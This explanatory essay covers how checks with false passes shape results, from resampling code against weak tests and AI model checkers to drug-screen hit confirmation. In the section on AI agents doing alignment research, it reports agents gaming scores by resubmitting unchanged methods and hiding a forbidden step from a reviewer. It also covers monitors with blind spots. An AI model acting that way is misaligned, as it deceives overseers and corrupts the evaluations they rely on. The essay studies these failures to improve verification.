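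Using independent screens also means screening more candidates, since few do well on several unrelated tests. Scannell and Bosley compared sequences of screens that each accept the top tenth of the original candidates, counting the top tenth by true outcome as good. With one screen that has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, 14 candidates are screened for each good one found. With two screens at 0.7 the number is 33, and with three at 0.6 it is 70, and both sequences accept a larger share of bad candidates than the single screen. With four screens, lowering the correlation from 0.9 to 0.3 raises the number screened per good candidate from 22 to about 739, and the share of accepted candidates that are bad from 9% to 52%. In these comparisons the screens correlate with each other as strongly as with the outcome, so the figures don't isolate the effect of independence.

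Every step in a long chain of reasoning or computer code has to be right. If 20 steps are each right 95% of the time and err independently, the whole chain is right only 36% of the time. Suppose the system checks every step with a power of 9 and redoes any step that fails. About 99.4% of accepted steps are then right, and so are 89% of finished chains. Checking only the finished chain, with the same power, would take fewer checks, but 83% of accepted chains would be right. It would also waste more work, because the system would have to run the whole chain about 2.6 times on average before one passed.

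### When new discoveries become rare

A system that searches the same field repeatedly also faces the contamination trap, in which errors outnumber discoveries once the easy finds are used up. Even a much stricter check than the one in the running example doesn't prevent it. If a check accepts every good proposal and only 0.5% of bad ones, then for each 10,000 proposals it accepts:

| New good proposals | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Ratio |
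|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 45 | about 22 good per bad |
| 1% | 100 | about 50 | about 2 good per bad |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 50 | about 5 bad per good |

The error rate of the whole collection rises more slowly than that of the latest additions, which can hide the problem. After one batch in which 10% of the candidates are correct, about 4% of the accepted items are wrong. If the system then runs 20 more batches in which only 0.1% are correct, it adds 200 discoveries and about 1,000 errors, and nearly half the collection is wrong. Someone who audits only the early items would find few mistakes.

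The example counts everything that isn't a new discovery as bad. In practice, some of the output may repeat good items the system already has, which does little harm. If half the output in the last row were such repeats, the ratio would be about 2.5 bad items per good one. A check with no false passes avoids the trap. Avestimehr and colleagues give the example of formal proofs, where a proof checker can rule out invalid proofs of a stated theorem however rare the valid ones become. The trap does apply to new molecules, because laboratory tests sometimes err.

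Errors do more damage if the system trains on what it accepts. In the paper's simplest model of retraining, an accepted item's odds of appearing again, relative to an item the system hasn't found, grow by a constant factor each round. If they grow by 10% per round, they are more than 100 times higher after 50 rounds. A bad item that passed once can therefore reappear many times, while good items the system hasn't found become less likely to appear. The paper proves that the system may never find some of these good items, even if it could have produced them at the start. Regularly pulling the generator back towards its original range of outputs limits this loss of variety, but doesn't remove the errors already accepted.

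These results come from a mathematical model that treats knowledge as a set of separate items, each valid or invalid, and leaves out correlated checking errors and delays. The arithmetic of the trap is simple enough to apply widely, but researchers have to measure in each field how fast discoveries run out and whether bad proposals also become rarer.

### When checking capacity is limited

Avestimehr and colleagues also consider a fixed budget. If generating a proposal costs g and checking it costs c, a budget of M covers M/(g + c) proposals. At $1 to generate and $50 to check each proposal, $100,000 covers about 1,960 proposals. Making generation free raises this only to 2,000, while halving the cost of a check raises it to about 3,850. When checking is the main expense, a cheaper generator helps little unless it also produces better proposals.

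Output beyond what a team can check is harmless if nobody uses it until someone has checked it. Suppose a team can check 1,000 reports a day, 90% of reports are good, and the check passes 90% of good reports and 2% of bad ones. The team accepts 810 good reports and 2 bad ones a day. If an AI system produces 10,000 reports a day and people use the other 9,000 unchecked, they use 900 more bad ones. If they set those 9,000 aside, they still use only 2 bad reports a day.

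In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu extend this problem to the whole economy with two cost curves. The cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. The cost of verifying it is

(expert's wage × feedback delay) / expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time until the true result becomes known, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. The formula includes this whole delay in the cost of verification because someone is responsible for the result for as long as an error could go unnoticed. With the same expert, a task whose result takes three years to appear therefore costs about 1,100 times as much to verify as one whose result appears the next day, even if both take an hour to review.

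Companies automate a task when doing so costs less than a person's wage, and can afford to verify it when that costs less than a set budget. These two conditions give four regimes:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

More computing power makes automation cheaper but doesn't change the cost of verification, so it moves tasks from the bottom row to the top row, including into the Runaway Risk Zone, where companies may use AI output that they can't afford to check. In the model, the loss from such output is the amount of AI work multiplied by the unverified share and by how far the AI systems depart from what people want. If AI work grows tenfold and the other two factors stay the same, the loss also grows tenfold.

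Automation can also raise the cost of verification. People gain experience by doing routine work, so if AI takes over that work, fewer of them learn to judge it. In the model's simplest version, halving the time people spend on routine work and practice eventually halves their experience, which doubles the cost of verification at a fixed wage. Realistic practice in simulations can make up for the lost work. Experts' corrections also become training data, which makes their work cheaper to automate.

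AI checkers can add checking capacity at a cost that falls as computing gets cheaper. But if they tend to miss the same errors that the generator makes, more output will count as verified while its quality gets worse. The model represents this as a penalty for correlated errors, which is large by assumption. Its real size would depend on how often the AI checker passes errors that the generator actually makes.

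The main results are proofs from assumed formulas, and the graphs are illustrations. The central claim, that automation outpaces verification, follows largely from including computing power in the formula for the cost of automation but not in the one for verification. In the model, better monitoring tools would lower the cost of verification by shortening the feedback delay, but they are a separate investment that society may or may not make. The model also counts a task as verified if someone can afford to check it, whatever the check's false-pass rate, so a cheap check that misses half of all errors would put a task in the Safe Industrial Zone.

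The paper takes its measurements from other studies. For example, it cites a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the idea that young people are losing work they would learn from, but it doesn't measure their ability to check AI output. Testing the central claim would require data on how the cost of checking the same kind of work to a fixed standard changes as AI improves. The paper doesn't estimate either cost curve from such data.

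## Benchmark experiments with automated checks

The false-pass rates in these models are assumptions. To measure a real one, an experimenter chooses tasks with known answers and keeps those answers out of the check. The generator proposes answers, the check accepts or rejects each one, and the experimenter counts the bad ones that the check accepted. People can rarely count these in ordinary use because they don't have the known answers.

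The known answers must come from a more reliable source than the check. If the same software tests both accept a program and grade the experiment, every accepted program counts as correct, so the experiment can't detect false passes. The known answers can also be wrong. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports a wrong official answer in its sample of 128 school mathematics problems. That problem was the only one for which one of the models never matched the official answer in 10,000 attempts.

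### Resampling code until it passes

A generator that is usually wrong can still solve a problem if it makes enough attempts and a check identifies a correct one. Brown and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs in open-source software. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%. With five attempts per bug, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also fixed more than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one, for less than a third of the cost.

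In these runs, each project's own tests picked out the working programs. Without such tests, most of the benefit disappeared. On 128 problems from MATH, the share that a small Llama model got right at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried three ways of choosing one answer from the attempts, using majority votes and a model trained to score answers. Although a right answer was nearly always among the attempts, the largest improvement in the share of problems for which a method chose one was from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

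For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the software tests gave inconsistent results on the same program. Two of the problems involve unordered collections, and some programs passed only when the items happened to come out in the expected order. Resampling makes this worse, because a faulty program that passes one run in ten has about an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 runs.

In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests rejected at least one solution known to be correct for 35 of 122 problems that had such solutions. Some tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several, and others used inputs that the problem had ruled out. Rejecting good programs means that the generator needs more attempts. That is the only harm if the tests never pass a bad program, but otherwise each extra attempt is another chance for a bad program to pass.

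Brown and colleagues could not count false passes because the same tests both chose and graded the programs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used two separate sets of tests. They took short programming tasks from two collections, HumanEval and MBPP, whose original tests miss many errors. Other researchers later wrote much fuller tests for both collections. The study used the original tests as the check and the fuller ones as the hidden answers. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

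The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong, and this relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For some models, programs that had passed the original tests were right less often than GPT-4o's unchecked first attempts. More attempts can't bring such a model up to GPT-4o's accuracy, because on any given task a program that passes on the thousandth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one that passes on the first.

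Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models write fragile programs that happen to pass the tests. Their main result could hold even if this were false, because the share of accepted programs that are wrong also depends on the base rate, meaning the share of all generated programs that are correct. If the tests pass every correct program and 10% of incorrect ones, about 19% of accepted programs are wrong when the base rate is 30%, but about 1% when it is 90%. Weaker models could therefore look worse even if their errors were no harder to detect.

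### How many attempts are worth making

Stroebl and colleagues also gave each model one point for an accepted program that was right and deducted a penalty, set between zero and eight points, for one that was wrong. A model scored zero if it found no passing program, and attempts themselves carried no deduction. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, meaning the model was not worth using with those tests.

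More attempts can lower the score because tasks differ in difficulty. The model solves the easy ones within a few tries, so later attempts all go to tasks where it is rarely right. Suppose that on each of 50 easy tasks, an attempt has a 60% chance of being right, and no wrong program passes the check. On each of another 50 hard tasks, an attempt has a 1% chance of being right and a 5% chance of being wrong but passing. Right programs always pass, and each wrong program that passes subtracts four points.

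| Attempts allowed | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted that are wrong | Net points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5 | 2.5 | 8% | 20.5 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 4.9 | 10% | 23.6 |
| 3 | 48.2 | 7.1 | 13% | 20.0 |
| 10 | 53.8 | 19.2 | 26% | −23.1 |
| 200 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 42% | −108.3 |

Someone who had to bear the consequences of the errors would stop after two attempts, even though 200 would be the best choice if only solved tasks counted. In the experiment, errors built up quickly for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so many more attempts were worthwhile with those models when penalties were low. Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference.

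All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. A stronger model gets more of these short tasks right the first time, which leaves fewer errors for the tests to catch. Better tests also help, since the fuller tests would have rejected every error the experiment counted. Most of those errors came from a minority of tasks with poor original tests. One of those tasks asked for the positive numbers in a list. An accepted program turned decimals into whole numbers, and the original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers.

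It is harder to say how much this helps in larger projects, because the fuller tests cover short tasks that each have a known correct solution to compare against. Stroebl and colleagues note that developers rarely have good human-written tests for new code, so an AI model may have to write the tests too, but they didn't measure how well that works. With any model, resampling can't reduce the errors that a fixed set of tests misses on a given task.

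### AI models as checkers

Many outputs have no tests to run, so developers ask another AI model whether the output is correct. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how often such a checker accepts wrong answers in cascades, where a cheap model answers every question and the checker either accepts the answer or passes the question to a more expensive model. The checker saw the problem and the worked solution, but not the official answer.

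In one experiment, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and GPT-4o-mini checked their answers. The checker accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers (95% interval 8% to 17%) and 55% of the 14-billion-parameter model's (44% to 66%). The rates for the three largest models were too close to rank.

A better generator thus had a higher false-pass rate with the same checker. This is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured something different, the share of accepted programs that were wrong. A stronger generator makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them may get through. Each Qwen model gave roughly 70 to 170 wrong answers to 300 questions. If the smallest gave 170 and the 14-billion-parameter model gave 70, the checker would have accepted about 20 wrong answers from the small model and 39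 from the large one. Assuming that it also accepted every right answer, about 14% of accepted answers would have been wrong for both models, so the larger model's accepted answers would have been no more reliable. The larger model would still have been more useful, because it gave many more right answers.

Rajput and colleagues explain the rise by saying that stronger models make subtler errors, but there are other possible explanations. A strong model fails mainly on the hardest questions, and GPT-4o-mini may fail on those too, however the answer is written. Mistakes in the answer key would also matter more. If the key marks a right answer as wrong and the checker accepts it, the answer is wrongly counted as a false pass, and such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors as real errors become rarer. Comparing models on the same failed questions, with the key checked by hand, would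 help to separate these causes.

A stronger checker accepted far fewer wrong answers. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got about 78 of 200 hard MATH problems wrong (39%). GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of those wrong answers, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1 and 9% for GPT-5-mini. Because the sample of wrong answers is small, the true rate for GPT-4.1 could be anywhere from 2% to 12%.

GPT-4.1 also escalated 46% of the questions. Rajput and colleagues conclude that a better checker cancels the savings a cascade is meant to provide. But even a perfect checker would have escalated 39%, because that many answers were wrong, so most of the escalation cost came from using a weak generator on hard problems. The figures imply that GPT-4.1 rejected about 18 of the 122 right answers, giving a true-pass rate of about 85% and a discriminating power of about 17. About 4% of the answers it accepted were wrong,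 compared with at least 21% for GPT-4o-mini.

Hajihashemi and Shen's results also suggest that small AI checkers miss many errors. Both results come from mathematics, where official answers make errors easy to count. Checkers may do better or worse on essays or legal advice, but measuring that would require a trustworthy grader.

### Monitoring a system with its own checker

A company that runs a cascade will want to know how many wrong answers reach its users. If it counts them with the cascade's own checker, the count will be misleadingly low. Rajput and colleagues demonstrated this with a cascade that retrained its cheap model, which had 7 billion parameters. In each round, GPT-4o-mini checked the cheap model's answers to GSM8K problems, a teacher model corrected the rejected ones, and the cheap model trained on the corrections.

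The training made the cheap model worse. The true share of wrong answers reaching users varied between 14% and 32% over the rounds, while an untrained copy of the cascade stayed near 13%. The dashboard showed about 3% throughout because it relied on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, so it left out errors that the checker had marked as correct.

The experiment used a single random seed for training, so another run might follow a different path. The gap itself is less doubtful, because the earlier comparison, which involved no training, had already shown that this checker accepts between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model of this size. A small independent audit would have exposed the problem. If 14% of delivered answers are wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain about 14 errors, whereas the dashboard would lead the company to expect three.

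Even training that works may leave such errors in place, because the cheap model learns only from answers that the checker rejects. None of the training runs on real models improved the cheap model, so Rajput and colleagues simulated a case where training does help. The simulated checker accepted about 76% of errors at the start. Over eight rounds, the share of delivered answers that were wrong fell from 33% to 25% and then levelled off, while the dashboard showed about 5%. With a perfect checker, the true share fell to zero.

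Using four checkers with different blind spots, any one of which could reject an answer, lowered the final error from 25% to 14% but required four times as many checks. Auditing a random 40% of answers and training on the errors found lowered it only to 22%, because most of the audited answers were ones the checker could already judge. The blind spots were built into the simulation, so it illustrates how errors can persist but can't measure how large the effect is in real systems.

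### AI agents doing alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some of its results are easy to score, while others depend on judgement. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on problems with easily scored results. The agents had to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw its score and tried again.

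The scoring made it hard to succeed by exploiting one weak test. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and for each benchmark the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its arithmetic mean would be 53%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents.

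For all ten failures, the method with the best score also improved the model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also helped larger models, and nearly always helped in conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over. This is direct evidence that several different checks can give better results than one, at least when a generator is searching for whatever passes.

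Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

The comparison favoured the agents, who could test and revise their methods, while the researchers submitted an idea once and never saw a result. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's abilities, so the agents had a low bar to beat. The study therefore shows how much an easy, informative check helps a generator that can use it repeatedly, and shows less about who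 has the better ideas.

An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 agent runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Inconsistent software tests can be exploited in the same way. Other agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

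They also had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is weaker evidence than the tests on hidden benchmarks because the same audit both guided the search and measured the result.

In an earlier project, Anthropic had nine agents work on another research problem with a numerical score. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, they reached a score of 0.97, where 1 means matching a model trained on correct labels.

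There is no such score for choosing which research to do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while another researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

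The researchers also often disagreed, giving the same answer on only 53% of comparisons before discussing the proposals. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their differences in pairs, then kept only confident judgements where the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. The 77% therefore applies to unusually clear cases. It also measures only agreement. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, and the researchers can share a mistaken view.

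By a rough calculation, such a judge would filter little. Suppose it accepted 60% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones, for a discriminating power of 1.5. If 10% of proposals were good, about 14% of the accepted ones would be good. A judge who was right 77% of the time on both kinds would raise that share to about 27%. Choosing between two proposals is a different task from accepting or rejecting one, but neither judge separates good proposals from bad nearly as well as the software tests or the stronger AI checkers.

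The two studies used different models and tasks, so they are not a controlled comparison. Two other benchmarks support the same conclusion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed research problems in AI development and had them design experiments, see the results and decide what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best expert attempts with less than half the compute (a 2.3-fold advantage, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models needed judgement about experiments here too, but each experiment showed them whether their last choice had been good.

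*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead had six models write over 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025, and compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models often chose similar broad directions but were much worse at matching the researchers' specific approaches. This measure also produces false rejections, because a good idea that nobody published that year counts as a miss. A direct test would require carrying out a random selection of the proposals, including ones the judges disliked, and each could take months of work.

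## Drug screening: how apparent hits are confirmed

Drug researchers have long tested large numbers of molecules to find the very few that are useful. In a large screen, robots test hundreds of thousands of molecules against one protein. A molecule that looks active in this first screen is called a *hit*. Many hits turn out to be inactive, so before relying on any of them, chemists repeat the test and run orthogonal checks, which measure activity by a different method. A hit that is still active after these tests is a *confirmed hit*. AI systems and other programs now choose many of the molecules to test, but chemists still confirm the hits in the laboratory.

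### The sequence of checks

In *Discovery of small molecule inhibitors that effectively disrupt IQGAP1-Cdc42 interaction*, Sayedyahossein, Smith and colleagues (2022) looked for molecules that separate two proteins, IQGAP1 and Cdc42, which together help cancer cells spread. They used antibodies to attach one half of a fluorescent pair to each protein. The pair gives off a certain colour of light only when the proteins are close together, so a molecule that separates them dims that light. Of about 78,500 molecules, they selected 439 that dimmed the light by more than 30%, didn't fluoresce themselves and had no chemical structure known to cause trouble.

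Only 198 of the 439 molecules (45%) were still active when tested again. A repeat test removes chance errors, such as a badly measured drop or a noisy reading, because these rarely happen twice to the same molecule. The repeat also took far fewer measurements, about 3,000 compared with about 314,000 for the first screen.

*Rescue of mutant gonadotropin-releasing hormone receptor function independent of cognate receptor activity* (Smith, Janovick and colleagues, 2020) gives figures for each stage of a larger search. Some mutations make the gonadotropin-releasing hormone receptor (GnRHR) fold wrongly, so it stays inside the cell and can't respond to its hormone. The researchers looked for molecules that restore this response, which they measured as a release of calcium.

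| Test | Compounds tested | Active |
|---|---|---|
| First screen, one measurement each | 646,275 | 4,820 (0.75%) |
| Repeat, three measurements each | 4,809 | 1,668 (35%) |
| Orthogonal test | 4,809 | 812 (17%) |
| Counterscreen without the receptor | 4,809 | 32 (0.7%) |
| Dose–response | 662 | 420 (63%) |
| Fresh powder samples | 74 | 70 (95%) |

About 3,100 hits failed the repeat test. They made up only 0.5% of the whole library, so a screen that wrongly passes one inactive molecule in 200 can still produce a list of hits that is two-thirds wrong. The pass rate rises in later tests largely because each test increases the proportion of active molecules going into the next.

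A *dose–response* test measures a compound at several concentrations. A real effect normally grows with concentration and then levels off, so the test removes compounds with erratic readings. It also identifies compounds too weak to pursue. Smith and colleagues kept the compounds that reached half their full effect at 5 micromolar or less. The test takes more measurements per compound than a simple repeat, but they needed to run it on only 662 compounds.

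Neither step removes a compound that interferes with the assay in the same way every time. A molecule that pulls an antibody off its protein dims the light as reliably as one that separates the two proteins. A *counterscreen* identifies such compounds by running the assay without the interaction or target of interest. Sayedyahossein and colleagues put both labels on a single protein, so there were no two proteins to separate, and identified 99 compounds as false positives. Smith and colleagues used a drug to stop the cells from making the receptor. Their threshold for activity was 41.6% in this counterscreen but 11.4% in the main assay, so they could have missed weaker interference. A counterscreen uses the same equipment as the original assay, so each measurement costs about the same, but researchers have to design the counterscreen first.

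Counterscreens can also reject good compounds. In one of the IQGAP1 counterscreens, the protein that carried both labels was Cdc42 itself. Two of the four compounds the study finally selected had dimmed the light in that counterscreen, so a strict rule would have rejected them, but a later test showed that both bind to Cdc42.

Molecules can also produce false hits by clumping together into tiny particles that block many different enzymes. *A high-throughput screen for aggregation-based inhibition in a large compound library* (2007) tested 70,563 molecules against β-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin and related antibiotics. Detergent breaks up the particles, so an inhibitor that stops working in detergent was probably clumping. Of 1,274 apparent inhibitors, 1,204 (95%) were clumping molecules. The screen tested every molecule at seven or more concentrations, so dose–response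 tests alone would not have removed them. The detergent check only requires running the same assay again with detergent added.

A follow-up, *Comprehensive Mechanistic Analysis of Hits from High-Throughput and Docking Screens against β-Lactamase*, investigated the other 70. Of these, 25 were relatives of penicillin that bond to the enzyme, 12 react with many proteins, and 33 either clumped after all or gave irreproducible results. None bound specifically and reversibly, as the inhibitors that the screen was meant to find would. When the researchers used a computer to pick 16 molecules from the same library and tested them at higher concentrations, two were modest inhibitors of this kind. The screen had produced over 1,200 false hits and missed at least two real ones.

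The 95% figure is probably high for drug screening in general. The Practical Fragments blog post on computer screening, *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), notes that the bacterial enzyme AmpC, a β-lactamase, is particularly prone to this error. Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026), in *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, found clumping in two of eight early hits. They had chosen their molecules by *docking*, in which a program fits virtual molecules into a 3D model of a protein and scores the fit.

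An orthogonal assay tests for the same effect in a different way. Smith and colleagues measured another chemical in the receptor's signalling chain, and 17% of the retested hits were active, compared with 35% in the original assay. Some of the difference may come from the thresholds, since a compound needed a 21.9% response to pass the orthogonal assay but only 11.4% to pass the original one. Compounds that failed only the orthogonal assay may therefore still be real hits.

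Sayedyahossein and colleagues then used an assay that differed more from their first. They added each of 44 potent compounds to the contents of broken-up human cells, pulled out the natural IQGAP1 with an antibody, and measured how much Cdc42 came with it. Only four compounds substantially reduced the amount. This assay took much more work per compound, with at least three separate experiments for each. St John-Campbell and Bhalay (2025) explain in *Target Engagement Assays in Early Drug Discovery* that fluorescence assays suit huge libraries because a machine can read many samples at once, while other binding assays suit smaller collections or only the detailed study of a few compounds. Chemists therefore usually run the slower assays last.

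Testing a fresh sample guards against a different error, which is that the old sample had decayed, picked up an impurity or been mislabeled. This costs more per compound than retesting the old sample, because someone has to buy or make the compound again. In the GnRHR search, four of 74 powder samples failed.

Testing close analogues costs even more, since chemists may have to make dozens of new molecules. If small changes to a molecule strengthen or weaken its effect in an understandable way, it probably fits a particular site on the protein. One early hit bound to the receptor but had no measurable effect on its function. Rachman and colleagues made analogues of it, and the eight best bound 10 to 140 times more strongly and did affect the receptor's function, so the original hit is very unlikely to have been a fluke.

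### CACHE #3: from 1,739 compounds to 28

CACHE, a series of blind competitions for computer-based drug discovery, publishes its failures, which companies rarely do. Each team picks up to 100 molecules from a catalogue of billions that a supplier can make to order, and an independent laboratory tests them. *CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for a protein that helps the virus that causes COVID-19 resist the immune system. All 23 teams used docking at some stage, and 17 used machine learning.

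| Stage | Compounds tested | Compounds kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fluorescence assay, one concentration, in duplicate | 1,739 | 302 |
| Same assay, three concentrations | 302 | 166 |
| Orthogonal binding assay | 166 | 28 |

The first assay was lenient, keeping any compound that reduced the signal by 30% in either of two measurements or gave an unclear result, for instance because it interfered with the fluorescence. This keeps the true-pass rate high and leaves later tests to catch the errors. The orthogonal assay, surface plasmon resonance (SPR), detects molecules attaching to a protein on a chip and uses no fluorescent labels. Five out of six compounds that reached it failed, even though they had already been through two rounds of the fluorescence assay. Of the original compounds, 1.6% were confirmed hits.

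The laboratory also looked for good compounds that the sequence had wrongly rejected. It soaked crystals of the protein in each of the 1,739 compounds and used X-rays to see whether the compound had attached. Forty-four had, but only 22 of these had shown clear binding in the SPR assay. When the laboratory ran SPR again on all 44, three more counted as hits, but they came too late to be included in the next round.

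By that standard, the sequence found 28 of 31 good compounds, a true-pass rate of about 90%. The real rate could be lower, because the X-ray search could find missed compounds only if they showed up in a crystal. The rate would be much lower if every compound seen in a crystal counted as good. But the crystals were soaked in solutions 50 to 100 times more concentrated than those in the first assay, so many of the extra compounds bind too weakly to be of much use. Whether they count as false rejections depends on what the chemist wants the compounds for.

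In the second round, the nine teams with confirmed hits chose analogues, and the laboratory tested 296. It put 174 compounds through SPR, including 16 from the first round that had been identified from the crystals, and confirmed 84, or 48%, compared with 17% in the first round. Analogues of a confirmed hit are much better candidates than new picks from the catalogue, so far fewer of them fail similar tests. The laboratory then tested the confirmed compounds on a human protein that binds the same natural molecule, to find any that would attach to both proteins.

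The hits were less original than the organisers had hoped. They had asked for new chemical structures without carboxylic acids, which cause problems in cells. Over 85% of the molecules the teams chose were new, but 27 of the 28 confirmed hits contained a well-known imitation of adenine, part of the protein's natural binding partner. The remaining hit is the least well supported, because its follow-up compounds were not close analogues, none of them worked, and attempts to obtain a crystal structure failed. If only new structures count, the yield was at most one in 1,739, or 0.06%.

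About 15% of the molecules contained a carboxylic acid despite the rule against it. A short program could have removed these roughly 260 compounds before anyone made them. Checking by eye may also have helped. Seven of the nine top teams said they would look over the computer's final selection, compared with 10 of all 23 teams, but Herasymenko and colleagues consider these numbers too small for a firm conclusion.

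The teams made their choices well before the AI models of late 2026, so the 1.6% is weak evidence about what current systems could do. Comparisons between teams are also uncertain. Wang, Mettu and colleagues (2026) report in *Targeting the RNA-Binding Site of SARS-CoV‑2 NSP13 by FRASE-bot* that their method produced four confirmed hits from 79 compounds in the previous competition, or 5%, while the average was 2%. With so few hits, the method's true rate could be from about 1% to 12%.

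### What a confirmed hit costs

Each confirmed hit in CACHE #3 took about 62 compounds in the first assay, 11 in the three-concentration repeat and 6 in SPR. Prices depend on the laboratory and the scale, but an example with invented prices shows how the order of the tests affects the cost. Suppose the three tests cost $10, $30 and $100 per compound. Testing then costs about $1,540 for each confirmed hit:

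| Test | Compounds | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assay | 1,739 | $10 | $17,390 |
| Three-concentration repeat | 302 | $30 | $9,060 |
| SPR | 166 | $100 | $16,600 |
| All tests | | | $43,050 |

Running SPR on all 1,739 compounds from the start would cost $173,900, about four times as much. If it also found the three rescued hits, each would cost about $43,600 extra. That could be worthwhile when hits are very scarce, but most projects would do better to spend the money on analogues of the 28 hits already found.

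If the supplier charged $100 for each compound, the compounds would add about $6,200 per confirmed hit, four times the cost of all the tests. Cheaper assays would then save little, but a program that doubled the share of good molecules in its selection would nearly halve the total cost per confirmed hit. A company that wanted only new structures would have spent the whole $217,000, for compounds and tests, on the single new hit.

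A false hit also costs far less at this stage than after years of chemistry and animal studies. In CACHE #3, each hit that advanced led to about 11 analogues, so a false one would have wasted about 11 compounds and their tests. Because mistakes cost more later, it makes sense to pay more per compound at each successive step, even though the tests reject fewer compounds.

### Molecules that exploit errors in docking scores

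Docking can rank molecules that nobody has made, so its libraries have grown far beyond what any laboratory could test. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* describes a search through 13.2 billion molecules. Larger libraries contain better molecules. When Rachman and colleagues docked 7 million molecules and tested 34, about 17% were active. When they docked 2.6 billion and tested 290, the share was again 17%, but the best molecule bound at least 14 times more strongly than the best from the smaller library.

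A larger library also contains more molecules whose scores are badly wrong. Suppose one molecule in a million scores far better than any real fit could, perhaps because the program accepts an impossibly strained shape. In a library of one million, a chemist who orders the 100 top-scoring molecules gets about one of these artefacts. A library of a billion contains about 1,000, enough to fill all 100 places. The program's average error hasn't changed, but the chemist sees only the top of the list, where the largest favourable errors collect.

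Drug chemists call these molecules "cheaters", although they are ordinary molecules that the score rates too highly. A longer search finds more of them, as happens with faulty code when a model resamples until the tests pass. A false-pass rate measured on randomly chosen molecules would therefore be much too low for the top-ranked ones.

*Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tests a remedy, rescoring the top molecules with a method that makes different errors. As Practical Fragments describes, the researchers began with 1.71 billion molecules docked against AmpC, of which chemists had already made and tested more than 1,400. They rescored these with a program that treats the surrounding water differently. Most of the real inhibitors had similar pairs of scores. Of 268 molecules whose scores were out of line, 262 were inactive even at a high concentration.

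That analysis used molecules with known results, so the researchers also tried the method on 128 high-scoring molecules that nobody had tested.

| Second score | Molecules tested | Active at 200 micromolar |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a likely artefact | 39 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 89 | 51 (57%) |

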